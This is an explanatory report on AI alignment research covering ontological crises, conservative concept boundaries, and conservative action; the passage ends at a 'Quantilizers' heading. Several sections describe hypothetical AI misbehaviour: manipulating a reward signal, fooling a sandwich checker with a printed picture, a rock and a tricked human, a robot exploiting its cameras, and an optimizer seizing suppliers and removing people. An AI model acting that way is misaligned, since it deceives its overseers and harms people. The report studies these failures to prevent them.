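# Conservative Concept Boundaries and Keeping AI Within Human-Legible Ontologies

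## Why a changed world model can leave a goal undefined

Conservative concept boundaries are limits that keep an artificial agent, a program that pursues a goal, within situations that its designers' concepts already fit. They are needed because people state goals in terms of some picture of the world, and an agent that learns will revise its picture. Terms that had a clear meaning in the old picture may have none in the new one. Researchers have looked for ways to carry a goal across such a change, with partial success. Conservative boundaries instead restrict the agent to goals, actions and models that people still understand, even though it may then do less.

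An agent's ontology, as the term is used here, is the set of things, properties and relations in which its model describes the world. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out that computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for the way a particular system represents reality. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and legal moves. Pärnpuu gives the example of a program for analysing genes, whose ontology contains base pairs and the laws that govern them.

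A goal has to use the same terms as the agent's world model. The agent chooses an action by predicting its results and scoring the prediction, and it can only score what the prediction contains. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that one can judge a concept good or bad only relative to a goal, but goals are also relative to an ontology, so an agent has to build each new ontology from the previous one.

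### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc was the first to define the problem, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for its desirability. The programmers wrote that rule for the agent's first ontology. If the agent upgrades or replaces that ontology, the original goal may not be well defined in the new one, and the agent cannot plan until someone or something resolves the problem. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He gave the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but if a quantum model replaces the classical one, the agent's ontology may no longer contain atoms.

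One way around the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same through every upgrade. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximizing the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc rejected the approach because people build agents to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change. The agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to bring about the change.

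De Blanc tried instead to translate the goal. In his test case, the agent's model is a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, a step into an end wall leaves it where it is, and its sensors distinguish only the left end, the right end and everywhere else. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so square 4 has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then the agent learns that the corridor has five squares. Almost anyone would say it should now stand at the new right end, though de Blanc would, at a stretch, also accept square 4.

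His method builds a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones and gives each new state the utility of whatever it maps to. The map can be probabilistic, so that one new square may correspond partly to one old square and partly to another. To find a good $\phi$ he builds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, in the opposite direction (it need not be a true inverse), and requires that each model can stand in for the other. Start on a new square, translate it into the old model, take a step there and translate back: the outcome should match what the new model predicts for that step. The same must hold with the roles reversed, and translated states must predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps that makes the total smallest:

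$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between squares under action $x$, $A$ holds the probabilities of each sensor reading, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. (The formula printed in the paper puts both maps around $A_0$ and $A_1$, which the sizes of the matrices do not permit. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.) A simple search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

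| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the new right end. This is an easy case for the method, because the agent can sense the right end directly and the sensor terms nearly determine the answer. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the same $\phi$ would give the five new squares utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would then get about half the full utility for standing in the middle of the corridor, although nobody decided that it should. De Blanc described the procedure as ad hoc, limited to models with finitely many states, and too computationally intensive for large ones.

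### The diamond maximizer

A corridor is an abstract place, and one might suspect that the trouble lies in how vague most real goals are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky picked a goal with as little vagueness as he could manage. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given all the computing power it could use. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. If so plain a goal is still hard to install, the difficulty cannot come only from the complexity of human values. (An earlier version of the page had three bonds where it now has four, and a reader queried it. Carbon atoms with three such neighbours make graphite.)

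*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, the alignment site that Yudkowsky started, describes a version of the problem in which the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. Their AI's model treats atoms as basic objects. It represents each carbon atom as a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to, and the utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. The AI then discovers nuclear physics through its experiments.

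Intuitively, the agent should conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky called this step utility rebinding and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's maps don't work here because they require two small models to compare, and each of this agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe.

Without rebinding, an agent that can consider only universes of classical atoms would be left with one simplest explanation for the quantum results: an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer. Yudkowsky did not claim to know what that would look like. The agent would behave the same way if it could consider quantum universes but its utility function found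 no type-6 tokens in them and returned zero. That constant adds equally to the score of every action, so those universes don't affect its choices, just as if it had given them a probability of zero. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a milder outcome for an agent whose goal refers to a model it has yet to learn. If nothing in the learned model matches the goal's specification, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match.

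Programmers could lose track of which part of an agent's world model represents carbon if the agent adopted new physics. Yudkowsky expected this to happen sooner for a more ordinary reason, when the agent reorganizes its model to save computing power. Any realistic agent would also work at several levels of detail at once, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, nobody had proposed a formal way to reason across such levels, even assuming infinite computing power.

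A commenter on the same page argued that this problem is a product of the example. Everyone agrees, the commenter wrote, that writing a goal by hand in terms of the agent's internal tokens could never work. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned from perception what a word refers to could use the same learning to find the referent again under new physics. The objection has force, because today's neural networks do learn their concepts from data, and many of those concepts look recognizably human. But a learned concept is only as definite as the examples behind it. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, and two more neutrons. No collection of diamonds that people labelled before they knew of neutrons could settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Yudkowsky's definition settles it by allowing "any number of neutrons", because he wrote it knowing about isotopes.

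### Unfamiliar inputs, changed features and open questions

The carbon-14 case, the discovery of nuclei, and an AI's ordinary encounters with new things are different from one another, but writers on the subject often conflate them.

In the everyday sense, an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. A program that learned to recognize diamonds from photographs of cut stones may fail on a rough diamond half covered in mud. Neither the program's model nor the concept of a diamond has changed. There is still a right answer, which any jeweller could give, and training on more photographs of muddy stones would probably fix the error.

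The agent's own features can also change while its inputs stay the same. When the diamond maximizer replaces atoms with nuclei in its model, its webcam still shows the same stone. The link between the goal and the model breaks, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. For ordinary diamond there is still a right answer, and the difficulty is getting the agent to find it. Pärnpuu, who treats the ontology identification problem as a group of several different problems, separates changes in granularity, where the agent describes the same environment in more or less detail, from changes in context. For example, pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another, a change in context that leaves the level of detail the same and so is closer to the muddy stone example than to the change from atoms to nuclei.

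Finally, human concepts themselves may be undefined for some cases. Arbital's example is the chimpanzee. Suppose we knew every fact about its brain, including that it has a smaller frontal cortex than ours, can plan, has some empathy and lacks recursive language. We still couldn't say whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something to care about as we care about people, because the category developed around whole human minds and chimpanzees have only some of the parts. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions, perhaps only to keep a utility function running, also decides, without meaning to, whether chimpanzees count. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, makes the related complaint that the usual examples have fairly obvious human solutions, and describes a scenario for which its author did not know what he would want.

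One event, such as the discovery of isotopes, can raise more than one of these difficulties, but each needs its own remedy. Training data helps with unfamiliar inputs, and a good translation helps with changed features. For an open question of value, people have to decide the answer, or the agent has to avoid the cases it affects until they do.

### Translate, extend or stay put

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about a pair of observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's variable is, if and only if hers meets two conditions. Mediation requires that the observations be independent of each other once her variable is known, so that it accounts for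 everything they share. Redundancy requires that either observation alone be enough to determine her variable.

The theorem holds because Bob's variable also has to account for everything the two observations share. Either observation reveals Alice's variable, so her variable is part of what they share, and Bob's must contain it. Being recoverable from each observation is also necessary for Alice's guarantee, because Bob could use either observation itself as his hidden variable. The theorem still holds when there are small errors in the conditions.

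Their standard example of a variable that passes is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, because distant parts of the gas share it and are otherwise independent. De Blanc's goal of a steady temperature therefore looks safer than it did in 2011, at least for a gas at equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, different regions have different temperatures and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only observations on which the two models agree, and many sets of observations have no such variable. Temperature is a favourable case, and it is unknown whether "person" or "harm" would pass. No translation can preserve a goal whose object turns out not to exist, as in Pärnpuu's example of an agent that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

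When a concept can't be translated into the new world model, a designer might extend it with a rule that covers the new cases, an approach known as concept extrapolation. The rule then has to give the results people would want on questions like the one about chimpanzees.

The designer can instead keep the agent where the old concept still works, and the rest of this report covers several ways to do so. A narrow goal gives credit only for results close to examples that people have approved, so that a tiny plastic model does not count as a smiling face. A limit to familiar actions restricts the agent to means that people ordinarily use or plans they have already accepted. Abstention means that the agent declines to classify or act on something unfamiliar and usually asks a human. But Arbital points out that "programmer" is also a concept in the agent's ontology, so an agent that can no longer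 find carbon atoms in its world model may also be unable to find the people it should ask. A legible world model has variables and predictions that people can read and check, so that they can see what the goal refers to after each change.

Yudkowsky thought ontology identification might be among the problems more easily avoided in practice, if programmers could read an AI's updates fast enough or if its representation were known and did not change suddenly. The simplest way to meet the second condition is to fix the ontology, but De Blanc had already written that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent".

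## Conservative concepts that draw a goal's boundary narrowly

Designers who cannot define a goal exactly can show an agent examples of it. Learning programs usually prefer the simplest rule that fits the examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* instead describes looking for a fairly simple rule that fits them but accepts as few cases as possible. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) lists finding such rules among the problems he thought ready for technical work. The AI he had in mind carries out limited jobs for its users, such as painting every car on Earth pink, and then stops.

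*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, illustrates the idea with an AI that has to make screwdrivers and has seen detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest description of a screwdriver may cover extremely tiny ones, which could be cheaper and easier to produce. But if the AI accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, it may report that it cannot make one, because it cannot copy any of them as precisely as the scans record them. The designers want a rule between these two, so that they can ask for a screwdriver and get a fairly average one.

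### Four rules for seven numbers

Arbital's example uses numbers. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers. So do "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and the bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19". One way to write the choice between them is to give each rule $C$ a score and take the lowest:

$$\text{score}(C) = L(C) + \lambda \log_2 |C|$$

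Here $L(C)$ is the length of the rule's shortest description in bits, $|C|$ is the number of cases it accepts, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer puts on narrowness. Setting $\lambda = 0$ selects the simplest rule, and a very large $\lambda$ selects the rule that accepts the fewest cases.

Description length depends on the language used. For illustration, suppose numbers run from 0 to 1,048,575 and naming one takes 20 bits, while the word "odd" takes 3 bits and "prime" takes 10.

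| Rule | Length in bits | Members | Wins when λ is | Largest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 3 | 524,288 | below 2.5 | 1,048,575 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 43 | 9 | 2.5 to 19.3 | 19 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 50 | 7 | 19.3 to 37.2 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 80 | 4 | above 37.2 | 19 |

The last column shows what a program returns when it searches for the largest instance. Under the simplest rule, it returns a number at the top of the range, and with no upper limit it would never finish, since 9^999 is odd too. Under any of the other rules, it returns 19, which the person has already approved.

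The narrower boundary excludes huge numbers, but it can still fail under a different search. If the program looks for the number with the most divisors, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" yields 15, which has four. If the person was thinking of primes, 15 is wrong, and the search found it because it is the least prime-like number the rule allows.

Bayesian inference gives some basis for choosing $\lambda$. If someone picked the four positive examples at random from the category $C$, each pick would have probability $1/|C|$, and the four together would take $4\log_2|C|$ bits to encode. Ordinary Bayesian inference therefore corresponds to $\lambda = 4$ (the negative examples barely change this), and it selects the odd numbers from 3 to 19. A designer who sets $\lambda$ higher is more cautious than the evidence requires. This calculation assumes random picks, however, and people who teach with examples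 seldom choose them that way.

Emma Borhanian, in a comment on Yudkowsky's list of problems, doubted that so few numbers could make "primes" a simpler rule than the bare list. The arithmetic partly supports her. If "prime" took more than about 14 bits to describe instead of 10, no value of $\lambda$ would select it, and a definition of primality from scratch could easily need that many. More examples would help, because each one adds 20 bits to the list while the description of "prime" stays the same length.

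### Why optimizing is harder than classifying

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. In the screwdriver case, the learned rule might constrain the object's shape but not its length. Short screwdrivers use less steel, so a program that minimizes cost would make them as short as it can.

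A classifier with the same flaw could work well for years, because people would show it objects from workshops and hardware shops, where there are no microscopic screwdrivers, and its average error would be low. But a search returns whichever object scores best, so one error anywhere in the space of possible objects can decide the outcome. Taylor and colleagues say that the negative training examples should represent the negatives that will come up in use, and that for an optimizer those are edge cases, which training sets often lack. Researchers can add them, but people find strange objects hard to label, and the neural networks of the time still had further adversarial examples (inputs on which a network is confidently wrong) after such training.

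Taylor and colleagues also considered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. By default, it would still find a simple separation between good and bad examples, and maximizing it would again produce edge cases. Another option was a generative adversarial network, in which one program makes objects and a second tries to tell them from the real examples. This pushes the first program towards ordinary instances, but telling objects apart can be far easier than making them. If a factory lacked the exact shades of paint used on the example screwdrivers, the second program would reject every screwdriver it made. They also considered using a network to compress each example to its important features, then generating objects that match on those features. But the compressing network may have adversarial examples, which match on the features and look nothing like a screwdriver.

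The classic case dates from 2001, when Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and using that recognition to set the goals of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that the question showed more concern for dramatic effect than for truth. In another reply, he wrote that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people and could not be fooled by a molecular picture.

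Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that this kind of accuracy was irrelevant. He imagined a machine trained with three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Once mature, the machine encounters a new smile, a few galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. It can easily distinguish a molecular face from a human one, but a rule that accepts molecular faces fits the training data exactly as well as a rule that rejects them. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and other things, so the rule a learner adopts depends almost entirely on its built-in preference among rules.

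Conservatism is a preference for narrow rules that fit the examples. Every smile in the photographs was on a human head, so a narrow rule would require a human head. Arbital suggests that it might also require the person to be feeling pleasure. That is less certain, because a rule that fits the examples can require only what they all share, and many people smile at cameras out of politeness. Even a correct boundary would not be enough. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that wires a human face into a permanent smile and then copies it, and Arbital grants that even an AI limited to familiar methods might hand out heroin.

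The benefit is clearer in Arbital's burrito problem. An AI sees five burritos and five other things and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule, it has no reason to exclude poison unless one of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. If the designers add one that contains botulinum toxin, the AI may still use ricin, and if they add one with ricin, it may still use radioactive iodine-131. Each negative example rules out one danger, and someone has to think of that danger first. A narrow rule is more like a list of permitted ingredients. None of the five burritos contained ricin or iodine-131, so it excludes both, even if no designer has heard of them. It also excludes harmless ingredients that the five burritos lacked, such as sweet potato.

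One might hope to avoid extremes by asking for an ordinary amount of something instead of the maximum. The blog post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* explains why this is not enough. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible gains by taking over the world, whereas one that wants exactly 15 seems to have no such reason. If it loses utility according to the square of its distance from 15, however, its expected utility is

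$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (E(v) - 15)^2$$

where $v$ is the number of widgets. Sensible production takes care of the second term. But random events make the number of widgets vary, which keeps the first term below zero, so the AI gains by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. It has an ordinary target for widgets and an extreme one for certainty. A narrow definition of "widget" doesn't affect this at all, since it settles what counts as a widget and leaves open how sure the AI tries to be.

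### The burrito, not the picture of it

A poisoned burrito can look exactly like an unpoisoned one, so if the AI draws a narrow boundary around camera images of burritos, the poisoned one can fall inside it. According to Arbital, the boundary therefore has to go around the causes of the images, as the AI's world model represents them.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano recalled a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that exploited this difference. The robot was learning to put a block in a slot, but it held the block far from the slot, at a point where its cameras showed the block as being inside. As Christiano remembered it, the researchers fixed the problem by adding data on the robot's joint positions.

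Better sensors may not keep up with a more capable system. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that must put a sandwich in a room, where a camera, a scale and a person at a button check its work. The AI could hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person. To rule this out, they suggest letting the AI watch someone bring in a real sandwich, then giving it the goal of producing a similar situation. The AI would compare short summaries of the situations, chosen to predict future observations well. The fake and the real sandwich produce the same readings now, but moving the camera would reveal the paper, so their summaries should differ.

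This fails if the AI plugs its own inputs into a simulation that behaves like a room with a sandwich whatever the AI does. Its future observations would then be no different from those in a real room with a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest considering the past as well as the future. Just before entering the simulation, the AI could still have looked and found no sandwich. If the summary may change only slowly over time, the situation inside the simulation has to resemble the one just before it, so it cannot also resemble a room with a sandwich. They had not worked this out formally.

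A learner must also choose among possible causes of its training data. Yudkowsky describes a user who waves strawberries in front of a webcam while a second user presses a button for each one. "Strawberry" fits the data, and so does "event that makes the second user press the button". An AI with the latter goal might study the second user's psychology and find other ways to get the button pressed. A conservative rule for the wrong concept would not help, because it would describe a narrow set of button presses.

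### Learning without false positives

Learning theory has an exact counterpart to the narrow rule, called learning with one-sided error. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) describes it before adding new results. A program learns with one-sided error if its rule is very probably almost right on new cases like the training ones and never accepts a case that the true rule rejects. The designer first fixes a class of candidate rules, and the program outputs the least rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that accepts only what every other fitting rule also accepts. If the true rule is in the class, it also fits the examples, so the program's rule never accepts a case that the true rule rejects, and its only errors are rejections of good cases.

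Sometimes there is no least rule, because two rules fit and each accepts something the other rejects. A class avoids this if it is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two rules in the class, it also contains a rule that accepts exactly the cases they both accept. Boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such as weight and length, have this property because the overlap of two boxes is also a box.

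Closure is sufficient but not necessary. Sharma and Sun's counterexample has two cases and two rules, each of which accepts a different one of the cases. No rule in this class accepts nothing, so the class is not closed, but a single label is enough to tell which rule is true. The exact condition, which they cite from a textbook by Natarajan, is that every finite sample consistent with a rule in the class has a least fitting rule, and that the class has finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, and a finite one keeps the class from fitting any data whatever.)

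The answer for the seven numbers depends on which class of rules the designer chose. If the class contains all four rules, the narrowest is the bare list. Without the list, the narrowest is "primes from 3 to 19", and without that rule too, it is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". The method does not favour simple rules, so a designer who wants a rule that is both simple and narrow has to leave the complicated ones out of the class.

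Sharma and Sun studied people who respond to a classifier, such as students who study harder once a school announces the test score it requires. In their model, taken from Attias and colleagues, a rejected student moves to an accepted position if one is within reach, and really acquires the qualities that go with it. An error occurs if the classifier is wrong about the student's final position. When several accepted positions are within reach, the model assumes that the student picks a wrongly accepted one if there is any. The paper is about school admissions and loans, but the mathematics also applies to an optimizer, because its search moves towards false positives as the people in the model do.

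In one of their examples, positions run from 0 to 1, people are spread evenly along them, and each person can move up to half the length. The true rule accepts everything from ¼ to ¾ except for one point. A finite sample contains that point with probability zero, so a learner that must choose a rule of this form will almost surely leave out the wrong point. Its ordinary error rate is zero, but at least a quarter of all the people can reach the wrongly accepted point, and in the worst case they all go there.

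The main theorem is that a learner that must pick a rule from its class can avoid this failure, no matter how far people can move or how the data are distributed, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and every sample with at least one negative example has a least rule that fits it, meaning one that accepts only the points every fitting rule accepts. The least rule is necessary because, without one, any rule the learner picks might accept a point that the true rule rejects. If rejected people can reach that point, errors concentrate there. Samples with only positive examples don't need a least rule, because if a large sample contains no rejections, the true rule probably accepts nearly everyone, and accepted people don't move.

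Sharma and Sun also allow the learner to output a rule from outside the class, in which case even a bare list can work. Their memorization rule accepts exactly the positive examples in the data, and it succeeds when there are enough of them that almost every qualified person has one within reach. The same kind of list left the screwdriver factory idle because the factory could not reproduce any approved object. How narrow a concept can safely be therefore depends partly on what the agent can make.

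All this assumes that people really improve. If they can fake their qualifications, no method works for every possible range of fakery, except in trivial cases where nearly everyone or nearly no one qualifies. Once the classifier accepts a single position, everyone may be able to imitate it. Narrowing the boundary doesn't help, for the same reason it doesn't help against a printed picture of a sandwich.

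### The price of a narrow box

The guarantee against false positives costs good cases, and boxes make the cost easy to calculate. Suppose the true rule is a box and the learner sees $n$ positive examples, spread uniformly at random inside it. Along one feature, the $n$ points divide the true range into $n+1$ gaps of equal average length. The smallest interval around the points leaves out the two end gaps, so on average it covers $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the range. With $d$ independent features the shares multiply:

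$$\text{average share covered} = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$$

With 100 examples, the smallest box covers 98% of the true one if there is one feature, 82% if there are 10, about 13.5% if there are 100, and about two parts in a billion if there are 1,000. The number of examples needed to cover a given share of the true box grows only in proportion to the number of features. For 100 features, about 290 examples are enough to cover half of it and about 1,900 to cover 90%.

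Whether a small share matters depends on the task. An AI that has to make one more burrito can do so inside 13.5% of the possibilities, or far less. But it can't do the task if the burrito must also suit a customer who can't eat wheat and every wheat-free recipe lies outside the box. The calculation also favors the method by assuming that the true rule is a box and that the examples cover it evenly. Five burritos from the same restaurant would produce a much smaller box than five from different cities.

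### Is it only a penalty on false positives?

A commenter on Arbital asked whether a conservative concept was just a simple classifier trained with a strong emphasis on avoiding false positives. Another commenter proposed a formula that weights false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives and adds a penalty for complexity. Machine learning has long had such methods, so little new work would be needed if they were sufficient.

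A large penalty for false positives may not be enough. In the example with seven numbers, "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes, so its penalty is zero whether the multiplier is 100 or a million. The choice then depends on the complexity term, which favors the simplest rule. The formula would behave differently if it counted false positives among all possible cases, but nobody has labelled those. A reply on Arbital explained more generally that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. The AI then has no information about which rule they meant and can only stay very close to what they approved.

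A designer could treat every unlabelled object as a negative example until someone says otherwise. This is close to the size term in the score above, and it raises a problem that is easy to miss with whole numbers. There are infinitely many possible screwdrivers, so "as few as possible" has to mean the smallest volume in some space of features, and volume depends on the scale. Suppose lengths range from a thousandth of a millimetre to one metre. On a linear scale, lengths under a millimetre make up 0.1% of the range, so a rule that accepts every length is hardly larger than one that excludes them. On a logarithmic scale, they make up half the range, so the rule that accepts every length is twice as large. The examples don't determine which scale to use, and it is disputed whether anyone could choose one without already knowing what people care about.

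### "Most likely to be a burrito"

Christiano (2016) had another reason to doubt that conservative concepts needed separate work. A comment on the burrito problem, dated 16 March 2016, proposed using a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The AI would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing.

His idea works well with the four number rules. If each rule has a probability of one quarter, then 3, 5, 13 and 19 certainly belong, because they satisfy all four. The primes 7, 11 and 17 satisfy three, so each has a 75% probability of belonging, while 9 and 15 have 50% and 21 has 25%. A program designed to pick the most probable member will choose an approved example, or one of the missing primes if it needs a new number. It therefore behaves conservatively without being instructed to. Taylor and colleagues mention a similar definition,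 in which the conservative concept is the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. Programs that ask a human whenever their plausible hypotheses disagree use the same idea.

But much depends on the probabilities. If they are based only on simplicity, using the description lengths in the table, "all odd numbers" gets almost all the weight, and 7 is more probable than 21 by only about one part in a trillion. Any slight advantage of 21 in cost or size would outweigh that difference.

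Yudkowsky raised a different objection. If the negative examples were stale burritos and the positive ones fresh, an AI that maximizes the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness and then keep going until the result was fresher than any real burrito. The AI might avoid this by considering the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, but he did not find it obvious that it would. It might also model the people who judge burritos and make a weird object whose appearance somehow leaves them absolutely certain that it is a burrito. He allowed that fitting many hypotheses at once could turn out to be a form of conservatism, or even that maximizing over the mixture of hypotheses might work in practice.

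Christiano's proposal does so well on the number rules because they have only yes-or-no outputs. But a hypothesis whose confidence keeps rising with freshness peaks at the extreme, and averaging several such hypotheses doesn't move the peak back to the middle. His proposal therefore needs hypotheses that level off or turn down outside the range of the examples, and a method that reliably produces those has already solved most of the problem of learning conservative concepts.

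Three days later Christiano distinguished two goals a designer might have. The first is for the AI to generalize the word "burrito" as people intend, which he felt hopeless about. The second is only for the AI to avoid mistakes about what a judge would accept, where the judge is a process people can actually run to decide whether something is a burrito. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI that earns reward from the judge will learn it without help, since making definite burritos is a good way to earn reward. He thought the case for leaving conservatism to the learner was quite strong.

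Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from a few burritos looked much easier than building the judge. An ideal judge would have to recognize every poison that people could detect with enough computing power, and the AI must not be able to seize control of the reward or use a poison unknown to the builders. Christiano answered that the key question was how powerful the judge has to be. If it needs to be only modestly stronger than the AI, the plan would take a manageable amount of resources. The judge could check one burrito in a hundred with 50 times the AI's resources, and on average it would use half as much as the AI. Christiano thought a modestly stronger judge would probably be enough but was not certain, and he called this question the biggest open problem in his approach.

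Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the AI has a judge that nobody can fool. If it does, conservatism is a question of how to learn efficiently. Otherwise, the AI has only its examples to guide it, and staying near them is one of the few protections available.

### Is there one right degree of narrowness?

Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts are a "natural kind", a category that exists whether or not people find it useful. They could say that a conservative concept is neither the smallest nor the simplest one possible, but beyond that they could only appeal to intuition.

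Once the designer has fixed a language and a class of rules, the ends of the scale are well defined as the shortest fitting rule and, where it exists, the least one. Between them, the choice of rule depends on a weight, $\lambda$. In the number example, four different rules score best in turn as $\lambda$ rises, and a small change in how much the word "prime" adds to a rule's length removes one of them. People still agree fairly well on what an average screwdriver is, perhaps because the world contains real clusters of screwdrivers and burritos, with few objects in between, so many different weights give nearly the same boundary. There is less reason to expect this for concepts with many intermediate cases, such as harm.

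### Dangerous cases inside the boundary

Arbital itself warns against relying on a narrow boundary to prevent disasters. A powerful optimizer will search the boundary for loopholes just as it would the goal, looking for the most extreme instance the boundary allows. Even a fairly simple and conservative concept may include some dangerous instances.

A box again shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 positive examples with 100 features each, and a program gains by making every feature as large as possible. It picks the corner of the box, where each feature equals the highest value that any example had. On average those values lie at 99% of the true range. The chance that an ordinary example would have all 100 features that high is about one in $10^{200}$. If the true rule is a box, the corner is safe. But safety often depends on how features combine. A rule that limits each drug's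 dose separately would accept two drugs that are each harmless at the doses in the examples but kill the patient when taken together.

Arbital offers two possible reinforcements. The AI could flag unusual instances and show them to a user before acting, though users can miss things or be misled. Alternatively, the definition of "conservative" could exclude any instance that is the only accepted one with some special property the optimizer is looking for. This would exclude both the corner of the box and the number 15 in the search for divisors. It might also exclude far too much, because everything the AI plans has the special property of being planned by the AI.

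## Conservative action that stays close to what trusted agents do

Even a narrow definition of a burrito doesn't specify how an AI should get one. The AI could buy ingredients and cook them, or it could build a nanomachine that assembles the burrito from molecules. Arbital calls the first plan conservative because its steps resemble the usual ways of making burritos or the steps of plans that people have already approved. Cooking also seems less likely than the nanomachine to produce a poisonous burrito.

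In Arbital's other example, an AI watches people play a computer game and then plans how a character will move a box to the end of a room. The character can fly, but a conservative plan has it walk, as all the players did. Flying would probably do no harm here, but the restriction matters more when another safeguard fails. Suppose an AI has to paint cars pink with few side effects, and a loophole in its measure of side effects lets it turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. A conservative AI would still reject this plan because it requires steps no car painter has ever taken, such as dismantling stars for material.

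### Avoiding unfamiliar steps or flagging them

A designer can have the AI generate only plans made of familiar steps, or let it search freely but require it to flag any unfamiliar step for a human to check before it acts. Flagging helps when an unfamiliar plan is better on other grounds, for instance if the nanomachine would have fewer side effects than any way of cooking.

An AI restricted to familiar steps may find no plan for a job that people have never managed, but no one has to judge anything unfamiliar. With flagging, someone has to decide from the nanomachine's design whether its product is safe to eat. People can be poor inspectors even when they are safe to copy. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that human monitors may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that they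 would never stumble into it themselves.

Free search may also find the one strange step that the familiarity test wrongly passes, as with the screwdrivers. An AI that builds its plans from a list of approved steps never considers that step.

Both designs need to measure how familiar a step is, and the answer depends on how one describes the step. "Heat the beans" describes cooking them on a stove and, loosely, warming them with a nanomachine. If the description includes exact hand movements, no two cooks do the same thing. If the AI compares steps using the features of its own world model, the comparison may also change whenever the model does.

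The formal proposals avoid part of this difficulty by using a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution over the agent's outputs, such as the words it writes or the commands it sends to a motor. The possible outputs stay the same when the agent replaces atoms with nuclei in its model. But a familiar output can have unfamiliar effects in a new situation, so the distribution has to reflect what trusted agents would do there, even if none has been in that situation.

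### Quantilizers

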